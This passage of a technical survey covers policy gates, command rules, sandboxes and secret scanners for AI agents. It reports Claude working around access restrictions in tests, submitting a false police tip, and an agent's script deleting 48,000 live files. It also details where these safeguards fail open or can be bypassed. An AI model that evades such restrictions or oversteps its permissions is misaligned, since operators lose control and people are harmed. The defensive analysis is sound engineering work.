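0.36 × 33.3 + 0.64 × (−2.5) ≈ 12.0 − 1.6 = 10.4 points

The stronger model attempted fewer violations but seems to have made better use of the gate's refusals. If that pattern holds, gates could remain useful for some time as models improve, though the evidence is weak because there were so few tasks.

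A company can use this arithmetic to guess how much gates would help its own agent. If only 5% of its tasks triggered a block, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points, overall success would rise by about one point. The choice of tasks can also make the benefit look larger than it is. The gain was 30.0 points on eight airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues picked because they had many violations.

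### When the tools already check

The researchers also tested gates in two settings where they expected little benefit. On eight of the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 with them. The difference is within the range of chance, and the coding error that blocked corrected second attempts explains most of it. The researchers also ran 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models use tools, with a gate that checked whether the requested function existed. The gate never blocked anything, and the success rate was 51.0% with it, compared with 52.5% without.

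FORGE's results fit this pattern, since FORGE helped much more on airline tasks than on retail ones. If a company controls a tool's code, building the rule into the tool may be simpler than adding a gate that repeats the check.

Some rules are hard to build into a tool. A retail tool can look up whether an order is pending, but it usually has no record of whether the customer agreed to the change. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guard across τ²-bench. The guard blocked 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation and 268 calls involving an order, booking or other resource that did not belong to the customer. The two counts overlap slightly.

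### A gate that is always wrong in the same way

A deterministic gate's record is easy to audit because each mistake comes from a rule that someone can find and correct. Reddy and colleagues compared the four gates in their main experiment with the reference solutions. The comparison included a fifth gate, on changes to basic economy tickets, that they had left out of that experiment. They also removed each of the five gates in turn and measured how the agent's success changed.

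| Gate | Correct blocks | Precision | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 of 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read-first | 70 of 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 2 of 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 15 of 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 of 9 | 100% | +4 |

Removing four of the five gates raised success. Removing the baggage gate helped because almost all its blocks stopped a change that the task required. The read-first gate also made 20 false blocks.

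The passenger gate's 4-point difference is harder to explain, because all nine of its blocks were correct. A correct block can still make a task fail if the agent then wastes the rest of the conversation. But nine blocks can hardly account for 4 points, which would be ten attempts if each comparison used 250, as the main experiment did. Chance probably produced much of the difference, and may also have produced the 2-point loss without the cancellation gate.

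The researchers conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for nearly all the benefit. Its 161 correct blocks are better evidence for this than the removal test. The removal test also isn't good evidence that fewer gates are better, because a suite of six gates reached 46.0%, beating the four-gate suite.

A gate's effect can also change with the model. With gpt-5.2, success fell on three tasks in which a gate blocked something. A company that switches models should repeat the audit, even if the policy and gates stay the same.

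### Guard code compiled from a policy document

IBM researchers had found a similar gain on an earlier version of the airline benchmark. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe software that turns a company's policy document into checks on each tool. Before the agent starts work, language models link passages of the policy to the tools they govern, write examples of permitted and forbidden requests, and turn those examples into tests. They then write guard code and revise it until it passes the tests or the attempts run out. While the agent works, the guard code checks each tool call before it runs. If a call breaks a rule, the agent gets an explanation and has to revise its plan.

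The team tested the guards on the 22 of 50 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Average success rose from 45.0% to 68.5%. The agent solved 11 tasks on all ten attempts, up from 5.

These 22 tasks were unusually favourable to guards. If results on the other 28 had stayed the same, the 23.5-point gain would have been about 10 points across all 50, close to what Reddy and colleagues found with hand-written gates.

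Zwerdling and colleagues also tested two versions that the later study did not, in which they gave the agent the policy again before every action and asked it to reconsider. One version used the full document, and the other used a compact list of the rules for each tool. Neither version solved more than 6 of the 22 tasks on every attempt. Repeating the policy was much less effective than enforcing it, at least with the models of the time.

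The best model's guard code passed 82% of the researchers' 61 handwritten tests when a person had matched the rules to the tools, and 75% when software had done the matching. A rule set with many mistakes can evidently still help on tasks full of violations. It could do more harm among ordinary customers, whose requests are mostly legitimate, because a guard would have fewer violations to catch and more valid requests to block by mistake.

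### Counting false blocks as well as violations

A gate that refused everything would prevent every violation, so a fall in violations means little unless task success is also measured. Several studies from 2026 measure both.

In *NOMOS*, which also compiles written policies into gates, an agent without a gate broke a rule in 234 of its 353 changes to the airline database (66.3%). With the gate, it broke a rule in 3 of 116 (2.6%), while permitted changes fell only slightly, from 119 to 113. On retail tasks, violations fell from 188 of 611 changes to 40 of 582, and permitted changes rose from 423 to 542.

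The results were more mixed with another model, Llama-3.3-70B. Airline violations fell from 359 of 413 changes to 2 of 28, but permitted changes also fell, from 54 to 26. Task success still rose, so the tasks may not have needed some of the lost changes.

The violation rate without a gate also depends on how strictly the policy is read. *NOMOS* reports 66.3% under a strict reading of the airline's rule on customer confirmation, and 36.8% under a looser one that lets one confirmation cover a batch of changes. *LEANGUARD* flags 9.7% of unguarded conversations on the wider benchmark, but it counts conversations instead of changes, uses another model to find the violations and tests different agents. The two papers' rates are therefore not comparable, and a company has to measure the rate for its own agents.

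*TACT-Bench* (2026) gives a useful breakdown of what blocks do to ordinary customers. It compares two defences over 1,242 harmless conversations each. One, called Tool-Guard, stepped in during 2.6% of the conversations, and every call it blocked was one that the task did not authorize. The other, Policy-Guard, holds back a call until the agent has completed a checklist, and it stepped in during 24.7%. Its 374 blocked calls fall into these groups:

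- 52 were not authorized, so the block was correct.
- 175 were authorized but came too early. The agent completed the missing step, such as getting the customer's confirmation, and the call then went through.
- 147 were authorized and never went through.

Policy-Guard's false blocks delayed 175 calls and caused 147 others to be lost. A single count would combine the two, although a delay means perhaps one extra question for the customer and a lost call usually makes the whole task fail. The lost calls occurred in 101 conversations, 100 of which failed. Overall, Policy-Guard increased failures from 91 to 174.

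Small error rates also add up over a long task. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trains a model-based guard, which is not deterministic, and reduces its missed violations from 27.1% to 18.8%. The share of rule-abiding runs in which it raised at least one false alarm rose from 61.1% to 66.7%. Those runs contain about 15 calls on average. If each call had an independent chance f of a false block, the chance of at least one in n calls would be:

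1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a guard wrongly blocks 7% of legitimate calls and its errors are independent, it could interrupt about 66% of legitimate jobs that make 15 calls each. A fixed rule's errors aren't independent, because it blocks the same legitimate action every time. Its false blocks therefore tend to be concentrated in certain tasks, which fail however often the agent tries, while other tasks are unaffected.

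We learn even less from counting blocks without checking them. *POLAR* (2026) breaks down 1,745 blocks by cause. Nearly half came from a rule that fails closed when a call has effects outside the system, although such calls were a small part of what the agents could do. The study also found that its gate blocked too many retail returns and exchanges, where the right decision depends mainly on what the customer wants. It warns that the number of blocks does not establish how much harm they prevented. A rising count could result from more attempted violations, a worse rule or one agent stuck in a loop.

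### Finding false blocks before they reach customers

*NOMOS* looks for bad rules by replaying each rule over recorded runs in which an agent without a gate completed its task, and counting the calls the rule would have refused. A good rule should refuse few calls in these runs, while a rule that misstates the policy may refuse nearly all of them.

The method caught a faulty rule for a telephone company. The policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before asking the customer to pay it, but the compiler banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. In the recorded runs, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition was also attached to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was to remove the condition from the payment tool and keep it on the line-restoration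 tool.

When a rule would have refused a call, the recording used in replay still continues as if the call had gone through, whereas a live agent would have changed its plan. The counts therefore show where a rule would interfere, but a company needs a live trial to learn whether the agent would recover.

Stopping attacks sometimes means blocking legitimate actions too, which can sharply reduce task success. In AgentDojo's workplace-chat suite, one rule in *NOMOS* checked for an argument that the tool didn't have, so it never blocked anything. An automatic repair made the rule apply to any target the user had not named. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many companies would switch off a gate that reduced task success this much.

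### What agents do after a refusal

The best outcome is that the agent changes its plan. Examples include the 175 delayed calls in *TACT-Bench* and the drug-safety agents that asked for approval after FORGE blocked their queries. A refusal for a missing step is easy to act on, because the agent can complete the step and resend the call.

Other agents repeat the blocked call. In one airline task of Reddy and colleagues, the agent kept retrying a call that the gate refused, and it failed all five attempts. The gate prevented the forbidden change each time, but the customer got no help. *PolicyGuard* (2026) found that guards of the kind Zwerdling and colleagues built made conversations 19% to 28% longer because agents retried after blocks. Its own verifier, which uses a language model, made them 3% to 13% longer. It blocked about half as often and gave the agent instructions for fixing the problem,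 which usually resolved it in one or two exchanges.

An agent may also look for another route to the same result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from its own tests and internal work. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used an outside web service to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some cases involved government websites. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so an operator can't tell from Anthropic's report how common this behaviour is.

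These cases suggest that refusals should be worded carefully. If a tool returns "request failed" when a rule prohibits the action, the agent may sensibly try another way, as it would when debugging a program. A clearer refusal names the rule and states whether the agent can do anything about it. For a missing step, that might be "The customer must confirm this change first." For a forbidden result, it might be "This fare cannot be cancelled by any method. Tell the customer or pass the case to a person."

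*NOMOS* returns the rule's name and the policy sentence behind it. Reddy and colleagues also return a reason, and acknowledge that part of their gain may come from this information rather than the block itself. The wording is still only an instruction, so the other route needs its own gate.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude submitted an invented tip about an unsolved killing. The prompt told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but it did not mention submitting forms in general. This list of forbidden actions left out the one that mattered, a weakness Saltzer and Schroeder saw in such lists. A gate that permitted only reading would have stopped the form without anyone having to foresee it. Anthropic has since switched off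 live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

A stopping rule ends the task and alerts a person after a set number of refusals, which the harness counts as part of the recorded state. The right number depends on the kind of refusal. Stopping at the first one would have prevented all 175 of the calls in *TACT-Bench* that were refused for a missing step and later succeeded, so a company might allow three or four refusals of that kind. For an attempt to reach a forbidden system, one may be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar control for agents that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That control is triggered by a trained classifier rather than a fixed rule,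 but a company could attach the same response to a deterministic gate.

Retries after approval need a limit too. If a customer approves a change and the tool then fails, an agent might try again with slightly different details and end up doing something the customer didn't agree to. *NOMOS* therefore uses up the approval on the first attempt, even if the attempt fails, and the agent has to ask again. This means the customer has to answer an extra question even when the failure was only a technical fault.

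## Command rules and sandboxes for coding agents

A refund tool takes an order number and an amount, so a rule for it only has to compare the amount with a limit. Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, a program that reads text commands and starts other programs. The shell tool's one main argument is the text of the command, which can start any program on the machine, including programs that run tests, query a database or delete files.

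A command's text doesn't determine its effect either. `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, starts whatever program the project's settings file names, so editing that file can change what the command does. The effect can also depend on the current folder, the files in it and the shell that interprets the command.

Gizmochina (2026) describes a developer who asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove Python's cache folders and reportedly lost the contents of an entire drive. The script passed a folder's path from one Windows shell to another that interprets quotation marks differently. It would have looked like a routine clean-up to someone reading it.

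Coding agents usually have two layers of control. Command rules check each command's text before the harness runs it, and a sandbox limits what the resulting programs can do.

### How Claude Code matches a command

An engineer who wants Claude Code to run the project's tests without asking each time can add `Bash(npm test *)` to the list of allow rules. Bash is the shell, and the asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers `npm test` with or without further options. Anthropic advises placing the asterisk after the word that determines what the program does, here `test`. `Bash(npm *)` would be much broader, because npm can also install and publish software.

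One line can contain several commands. For example, `npm test && git status` runs the tests and, if they pass, lists the files that have changed. Claude Code splits the line at the `&&` and checks each part separately. Under the ordinary settings, the line runs without a prompt if it meets this condition:

allow(line) ⇔ (no part matches a deny or ask rule) and (every part matches an allow rule or only reads)

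The example passes because the rule covers the first part and `git status` is read-only. If the second part published the package instead, Claude Code would ask the engineer. A deny or ask rule applies if any part of the line matches it, even a part nested inside another command.

Claude Code also removes a few common wrappers, such as `timeout`, before it compares the command text with the rules, so the engineer's rule also covers a test run with a time limit. If the agent saves the test output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against the rules for editing.

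If Claude Code can't parse a line, a rule for one part can't approve the whole, and a person has to decide. For unattended work, Claude Code has a mode that never prompts. In that mode it refuses certain calls that would otherwise need an answer, such as reading a file from another computer on the network. (Another mode uses a classifier to review actions, a subject for the section on model-based judges.)

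### Scripts that run before a call

Text patterns can't check some conditions. A company might want to block commits to the main branch of its code but allow them elsewhere, and the command alone may not show which branch the agent is working on. Claude Code can run a script, called a hook, just before a tool call. The hook receives the tool's name, its arguments and the current folder, and it can look up other information, such as the current branch.

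A hook reports its decision through an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. According to Anthropic, 0 leaves the ordinary rules in force, and 2 blocks the call and sends the hook's explanation to the agent. Most other codes usually mean that the script has failed, but the action still goes ahead, so hooks fail open by default. A typo in a hook could disable the check for weeks, with only an error notice in the session's transcript. A company that relies on a hook should use the setting that blocks the action when the hook fails, and test it by making the hook fail on purpose.

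When several hooks apply to one call, all of them run and the most restrictive decision takes effect. A hook can block a call that an allow rule permits, and it can skip an ordinary prompt, but it can't override a deny or ask rule.

A hook also has to cover every tool that can produce the effect it targets. A hook attached only to the file-editing tools won't run when a shell command changes a file. Anthropic suggests attaching it to the shell tools as well, or scanning the project for changed files at the end of each turn.

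### What matching text cannot guarantee

Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule for a command isn't a security boundary around the program. The rule covers the command as the agent usually writes it, but the same program can start in other ways.

A gap in a deny rule matters more than a gap in an allow rule, because it can let a harmful command through rather than just cause an extra prompt. Deny rules are still useful against ordinary mistakes, since an agent that runs a forbidden command by habit will usually write it in the standard way. They are much weaker protection when hostile text in a document has steered the agent toward a particular result.

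Command rules can also miss indirect execution. One approved command may start hundreds of programs, but the harness checks only the text of the original command. For instance, Claude Code's rules against reading a file cover its own file tools and the shell commands it recognizes, but not a script that opens the file itself. Adding more patterns won't help, because the harness never receives the text of those later steps. The check has to be in the operating system, which handles every attempt to open a file.

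### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reportedly lost about 48,000 files because a script treated links as ordinary folders. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* is based on the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account and notes that no one has independently confirmed the loss.

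The developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the first ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a mirror, a copy of the project where the agent could test its fixes without touching the working files. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy.

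The old copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. These led to the live project. The script followed them and deleted what it found there. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files, 7,332 from the old copy and 48,218 that the developer identified as live. The deletion took 103 seconds, at about 540 files a second, so the developer had little chance of stopping it by watching.

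The script also damaged the folder where Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, stores the project's history. According to InternetUA, Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer had no current copy on another machine.

The file paths did not show that the files were live, because a path through a link begins with the name of the folder containing the link. A rule limiting deletions to paths that begin with the mirror's name would have allowed the script to delete all 48,218 live files.

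The remedy is to check both the path the agent wrote and the location it leads to. Claude Code does this for its own file tools, including for Windows junctions. An allow rule applies only if it matches both the written path and its destination, while a deny rule applies if it matches either. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place, in case the link has changed since the check. But these checks don't cover files that a separate script opens or deletes.

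A clean-up script can avoid the mistake by removing each link without following it. A trial run that listed the real location of every file due for deletion would also have exposed the problem. The agent could forget either precaution, so a dependable gate would let the script write only to the mirror's real location. The operating system would then have refused every deletion in the live project, however the script reached it.

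### Limits in the operating system

A sandbox can limit a command without interpreting it. When a program tries to open a file or connect to a network address, the operating system checks whether that program has permission. Every program the command starts inherits the same limits, however the command is worded.

According to Anthropic, shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default read almost everything on the computer but write only to the working folder and its subfolders. Their network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested site against a list of approved ones. Requests for unlisted sites trigger an approval prompt, or are blocked if an administrator has chosen that setting.

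File and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent could send out any login key it can read if its network access isn't limited, and it could change the system's settings to gain network access if its file access isn't limited. Since the default lets the agent read so widely, a company would be wise to block the folders that hold keys and passwords.

Sandboxing can also reduce the number of approval prompts. People who have to approve every command tend to stop reading them carefully, so Claude Code can let sandboxed commands run without asking. Deny rules still apply, as do ask rules for particular commands.

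Claude Code's default sandbox settings have two weak points. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed, unless a separate setting makes it refuse. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent may ask to run the command again outside it. That request goes through the ordinary permission rules, and an administrator can turn the option off.

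These defaults might not have prevented the September deletion. They permit writes throughout the working folder, which could include both a mirror and a live project, so the engineer would have had to set a narrower limit. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also doesn't support Windows directly. Antipov points out that it requires WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows.

The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file tools follow the permission rules instead, and when the agent controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. Anthropic therefore considers the shell sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs. Its documentation suggests running the agent inside a container or virtual machine, which also confines the other tools.

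A sandbox can also have an opening that its owner approved without seeing the consequences. For example, if programs in the sandbox can contact a background service that runs outside it with broader permissions, the service might change files that the programs can't. To prevent this, the company can close the connection or put a gate on the service. An approved website can be a similar opening if it accepts uploads. The proxy checks the site's name but doesn't examine encrypted traffic, so a narrow list of approved sites is safer than a broad one. A company that needs more protection can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

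### How Codex divides the work

Codex also combines command rules with a sandbox, but it relies more on the sandbox. OpenAI turns network access off by default and typically limits local commands to the current workspace. Command rules serve as exceptions for particular jobs. In its own setup, for example, OpenAI lets Codex view and list pull requests through GitHub's command-line program without approval.

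A rule in OpenAI's Codex lists the words a command must begin with to match and gives one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbidden. If several rules match, Codex applies the most restrictive decision. According to *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex splits a simple line into separate commands, much as Claude Code does, but evaluates a more complex script as one command.

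In Claude Code, an allow rule removes a prompt, but the sandbox can still confine the command. In Codex, an allow rule lets the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. An overly broad allow rule can therefore do more damage in Codex, and a company switching between the two products shouldn't copy its rules unchanged.

Codex also has a native Windows sandbox. OpenAI's first version gave the sandbox its own identity in Windows's permission system, so that Windows could block its writes outside approved folders. According to InfoQ (2026), the later version runs commands under separate local user accounts and uses firewall rules to control their network access. The design also protects Git's internal folder. Such protection might have saved the project's history in the September case, even if the script could still delete the working files.

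### What the operating system cannot see

The operating system can identify which program opened a connection to a database, but it can't check whether the program then made the right change. Suppose a coding agent has permission to use the online shop's test database. The sandbox will allow a command that marks every order as refunded as well as one that marks a single order, because both use the same approved connection.

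The database is better placed to control this. It can give the agent an account that reads every table but changes only one, or limit the number of rows in a single update. If the agent makes its changes through a tool with separate fields for the order and the amount, a policy engine can check those too. (The section on merge and deployment rules covers cases in which agents deleted live databases.)

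A conventional sandbox also doesn't enforce the order of an agent's actions. It can let the agent run tests and commit code, but it doesn't require the agent to run the tests first.

### ActPlane

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns a project's own instructions into operating-system checks. They first studied the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules about what agents should or shouldn't do. About 17% concerned matters such as tone or reasoning, which the operating system can't observe. Another 38% concerned the contents of files, which other checking tools handle better. The remaining 607 rules (45%) concerned actions such as starting a program, changing a file or connecting to a network.

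Some of these rules depend on several events. Enforcing "Run tests before committing" requires a record of when the tests ran, whether they passed and whether the code has changed since. Four-fifths of the projects had at least one rule that depended on the order of events or the origin of data. Most rules also left out details that a gate would need, such as the exact command that runs the tests. ActPlane has a language model read the project and write the precise rule. Once the rule is in place, the check is deterministic.

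For a project in the programming language Go, the main part of the rule looks like this:

```
rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
  since write "**/*.go"
```

The second line blocks Git commits. The third makes an exception if the Go tests have passed with exit code 0. The last line requires that test run to be more recent than the latest change to any Go file. If the agent runs the tests, edits a Go file and then tries to commit, ActPlane blocks the commit. The full rule also limits the check to the agent's own programs and gives the agent an explanation.

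ActPlane compiles such rules into tables for a small program inside the Linux kernel. That program runs when any process in the agent's session starts another program, changes a file or opens a connection. It applies the rule even if the commit happens inside a script the agent wrote earlier.

Like FORGE, it can also track where data has been. A program that reads a file of passwords gets a label, which passes to any file it writes and any program it starts. Another rule can block network connections from any program with that label. As in FORGE, a label can spread to harmless work.

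Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from 15 projects, using five recorded runs for each rule. Two runs obeyed the rule and three broke it, one directly, one through a script and one through a file whose purpose looked harmless. After each gate responded, the agent could take up to five more steps, and a language model judged whether the run ended correctly. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen judgments and agreed with all of them.

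| System | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected | Rule-abiding runs wrongly disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model checking each tool call | 48.4% | 44 of 114 | 28 of 76 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 of 114 | 28 of 76 |
| Data-flow rules on tool calls | 48.9% | 41 of 114 | 24 of 76 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 of 114 | 1 of 76 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 of 114 | 18 of 76 |

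ActPlane's advantage came mainly from the indirect violations, where the gates on tool calls often had nothing to match. The systems performed about equally well on the direct ones. The overall gap therefore depends on the researchers' choice to make two-thirds of the violations indirect, and a company whose agents mostly break rules directly would gain less from ActPlane.

ActPlane detected almost the same share of violations with explanations (77.2%) as without them (75.4%). After a detection, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of cases with an explanation but only 31.4% without one. This is stronger evidence for clear refusals than the airline experiments gave, because both versions of ActPlane used the same enforcement engine and one had its explanations removed.

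The explanations also seem to have made false alarms more disruptive, since ActPlane disrupted 18 rule-abiding runs with them and only 1 without. Nearly all the false alarms came from rules that were too broad, and agents probably followed some mistaken messages that they would otherwise have worked past. After the model saw the violations it had missed and revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure comes from the same runs, so it doesn't show how well the revised rules would handle new ones.

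A separate test ran ActPlane on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks whose instructions led toward something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or wiping a system's settings. Without a gate, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of those, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it, or about 41 tasks, so roughly a third of its interventions were unnecessary. The test was fairly favourable to ActPlane because a model wrote the rules for each task after reading a description that often named the dangerous file or command. A user's request in ordinary work may not include that information.

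In some of the 28 tasks that ActPlane missed, the harm was in a chat message or in the contents of a file. In others, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database through a service, and the kernel checks didn't detect the change inside it. Zheng and colleagues propose extending the checks to the protocols these services use, so that a gate could check the request itself.

A rule that names one program also won't match a different program that does the same job. ActPlane can still detect the second program's file changes and network connections, so a rule on the protected file or address is more dependable than one on the program's name.

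The checks added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session with 32 rules. Building the Linux kernel, which constantly starts programs and opens files, took 6.5% longer with the same number of rules, and the overhead stayed below 8.4% with 100 rules. Language models take seconds to produce each step, so users of a coding agent would be unlikely to notice the delay.

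## Secret scanners

A sandbox limits where a program can write, but it doesn't check what the program writes. If a coding agent copies a shop's live payment key into a test file it has permission to edit, the sandbox allows it. The harm comes later, when the agent uploads the file and other people can read the key.

A secret scanner searches text for secrets such as keys and passwords. Code contains many harmless strings that look like secrets, so scanners combine several kinds of evidence to identify the real ones.

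### How a scanner recognizes a key

Many companies issue keys in a fixed format, which a scanner can match with a regular expression, a formula for a set of strings. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the pattern for keys from Stripe, a payment company. It requires "sk" or "pk", an underscore, "test" or "live", another underscore, and then 10 to 32 letters or digits. The pattern checks only the form, so a dummy key that ends in a row of ones also matches.

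If a key has no distinctive prefix, a scanner has to check the surrounding text as well. Keys for the fitness service Strava are 40 letters or digits long, like many other strings, so a scanner may also require the word "strava" within 40 characters. This method can still produce false matches. The scanner TruffleHog mistook "add-a-file-using-the-", part of a web address, for a GitLab access token because it was the right length and near the word "gitlab".

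For keys in unknown formats, many scanners measure how varied a string's characters are. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string that one character makes up, and the sum covers each different character. In "password", the letter s fills two of the eight places and six other letters fill one each:

H = −(2/8) log₂(2/8) − 6 × (1/8) log₂(1/8) = 0.50 + 2.25 = 2.75

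A scanner with an entropy threshold of 3.5 bits would miss "password" and every other password under 12 characters, however random. Entropy is highest when no character repeats, and a string of n characters then scores log₂ n, which is 3.46 bits for 11 characters and 3.58 for 12. Lowering the threshold would cause many false alarms, since the ordinary word "customer" scores 3.0.

Among longer strings, harmless text scores too high. The formula ignores the order of the characters, so the first 12 letters of the alphabet score 3.58. Basak and colleagues give the example of a key-like 47-character string and the phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which both score about 4.1, so no threshold can separate them. Git commit identifiers also caused many false alarms because they are long and look random.

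The most direct way for a scanner to test a key is to send a harmless request to the service that issued it, such as asking which account the key belongs to. With this check switched on, TruffleHog's precision rose from 6% to 90% in Basak and colleagues' tests, and its output fell from about 91,000 alerts to 611. But the number of genuine alerts also fell, from 5,426 to about 550. Many of the lost ones were presumably old keys that no longer worked. Others may have been live, because TruffleHog also drops a working key when it can't reach the issuer.

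Some secrets have no issuer that a scanner can ask whether they still work. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, no automatic validity check exists for 46% of the critical secrets it found. A scanner should therefore report secrets it could not check separately from those it confirmed do not work.

A live check also makes the result depend on an outside system. The same commit might fail a scan in the morning and pass in the afternoon because someone revoked the key at noon. An auditor can reproduce the decision only if the scanner recorded the issuer's response.

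Ordinary passwords are the hardest case because people can choose almost any string. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* acknowledges that regular expressions detect them poorly and produce too many false alarms. GitHub now uses a trained model that reads the surrounding code to judge whether a string is a password. Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub's model for secret detection*, report that the latest version cut the median scan time by 86%, which matters when a developer is waiting for the result. GitHub uses the model mainly to raise alerts. Its use for blocking uploads was still in private preview in October 2026, according to GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026). Such a model may find passwords that no pattern describes, but nobody can correct its mistakes by editing a rule.

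### Where the scan runs

The same scanner can run at several points between the agent's first edit and the published code. A later scan can prevent less.

| When the scan runs | What it can still prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| While the agent writes | The key entering a commit | The agent may have to ask for the scan |
| At commit | The key entering the project's history | The scan runs on a machine whose user can remove it |
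| At push | The key reaching the shared code store | A slow or noisy scan holds up everyone's work |
| After publication | Further misuse, if someone revokes the key | Other people may already have copied the key |

If the scanner finds a key before the commit, the agent only has to replace it with a reference to a setting stored outside the project. By the time of the push, the agent has to remove the key from the commit that introduced it. Deleting it in a later commit isn't enough, because the push uploads the earlier commit too.

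A scan in continuous integration usually runs after the push. It can stop the company from releasing the code, but by then anyone with access to the shared repository can read the key. The delay can be especially harmful on public sites. Basak and colleagues cite research in which attackers started using leaked keys within a minute.

### GitHub's push protection

GitHub, which hosts many companies' shared code, has a gate called push protection. According to GitHub's *What is push protection?*, the gate rejects a push that contains a secret it recognizes and explains why, so the developer can remove the secret and try again. It also checks files that people upload through the website and changes that programs make through GitHub's API.

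One version belongs to a user's account, is on by default and covers pushes to public repositories (a repository is a project's code and history). The other belongs to a repository, and an administrator has to switch it on.

By default, anyone with permission to change a protected repository can override a block by giving one of three reasons. GitHub records the override in the audit log, emails the owners and administrators who follow the repository, and creates an alert. The reason determines what happens to the alert:

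- "I'll fix it later" leaves the alert open.
- "It's used in tests" closes it immediately.
- "It's a false positive" also closes it immediately.

An engineer who reviews only open alerts would miss a live payment key that someone had labelled as test data. If only the account version is on, an override creates no alert at all.

An agent that works through a developer's account may be able to override blocks too, and a language model can easily supply a reason for doing so. A company can prevent this by limiting overrides to a few named people, who also review requests from everyone else. The agent's account should not be on that list, or among the accounts that GitHub lets a company exempt from the check entirely.

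Push protection blocks only some of the secrets that GitHub can detect. GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope* explains that push protection covers the most identifiable patterns, which cause the fewest false alarms. The list grows over time, and GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026) adds several types of key from Cloudflare, Figma and other companies. Some keys come in pairs, such as an Amazon key's identifier and its secret, and GitHub detects these only if both parts are in the same file.

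The gate also fails open. If the scan of a large push times out, GitHub accepts the push and scans it afterwards. GitHub does not scan pushes over 50 MB to public repositories. A company that wants a fail-closed gate could set its own push size limit and require developers and agents to split larger pushes.

### Scans an agent can skip

Agents can work with GitHub through the GitHub MCP server, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and tools. The server's secret scanning tool has been generally available since May 2026. When a user asks the agent to check its changes, the agent sends the code to GitHub's scanner, which GitHub says returns the location of each secret. The tool follows the repository's push protection settings, so the agent's scan and the check at push should give the same result.

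No scan takes place unless the agent calls the tool, and a standing instruction to scan before every commit doesn't guarantee that it will.

According to GitHub (2025), the server also automatically scans the input of every tool call to a public repository and by default blocks the call if it finds a secret. The user can override the block. The scan is partly a defence against hostile text in public comments, which might tell an agent to paste a password into its reply. An agent that follows such an instruction is unlikely to call a scanner first.

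In June 2026, GitHub extended another set of automatic checks to agents from other companies, including Claude and Codex. *Security validation for third-party coding agents* covers agents that work directly in a GitHub repository. When one of them writes code, GitHub scans it for secrets and security flaws, and checks any new dependencies against a database of known problems. The checks are on by default, but an administrator can switch them off.

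The agent can't skip this scan, but it handles the findings itself and "attempts to resolve" them before it finishes the pull request. GitHub's announcement doesn't mention a block if the attempt fails, so a company that wants one also needs push protection or a merge rule.

A company can also make an optional scan compulsory by adding a gate that requires the scan's result, as Palumbo and colleagues did for pushes. In Claude Code, a hook could run the scanner before each commit, but by default the commit goes ahead if the hook itself fails, so a check on the server is still useful.

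### How accurate the scanners are

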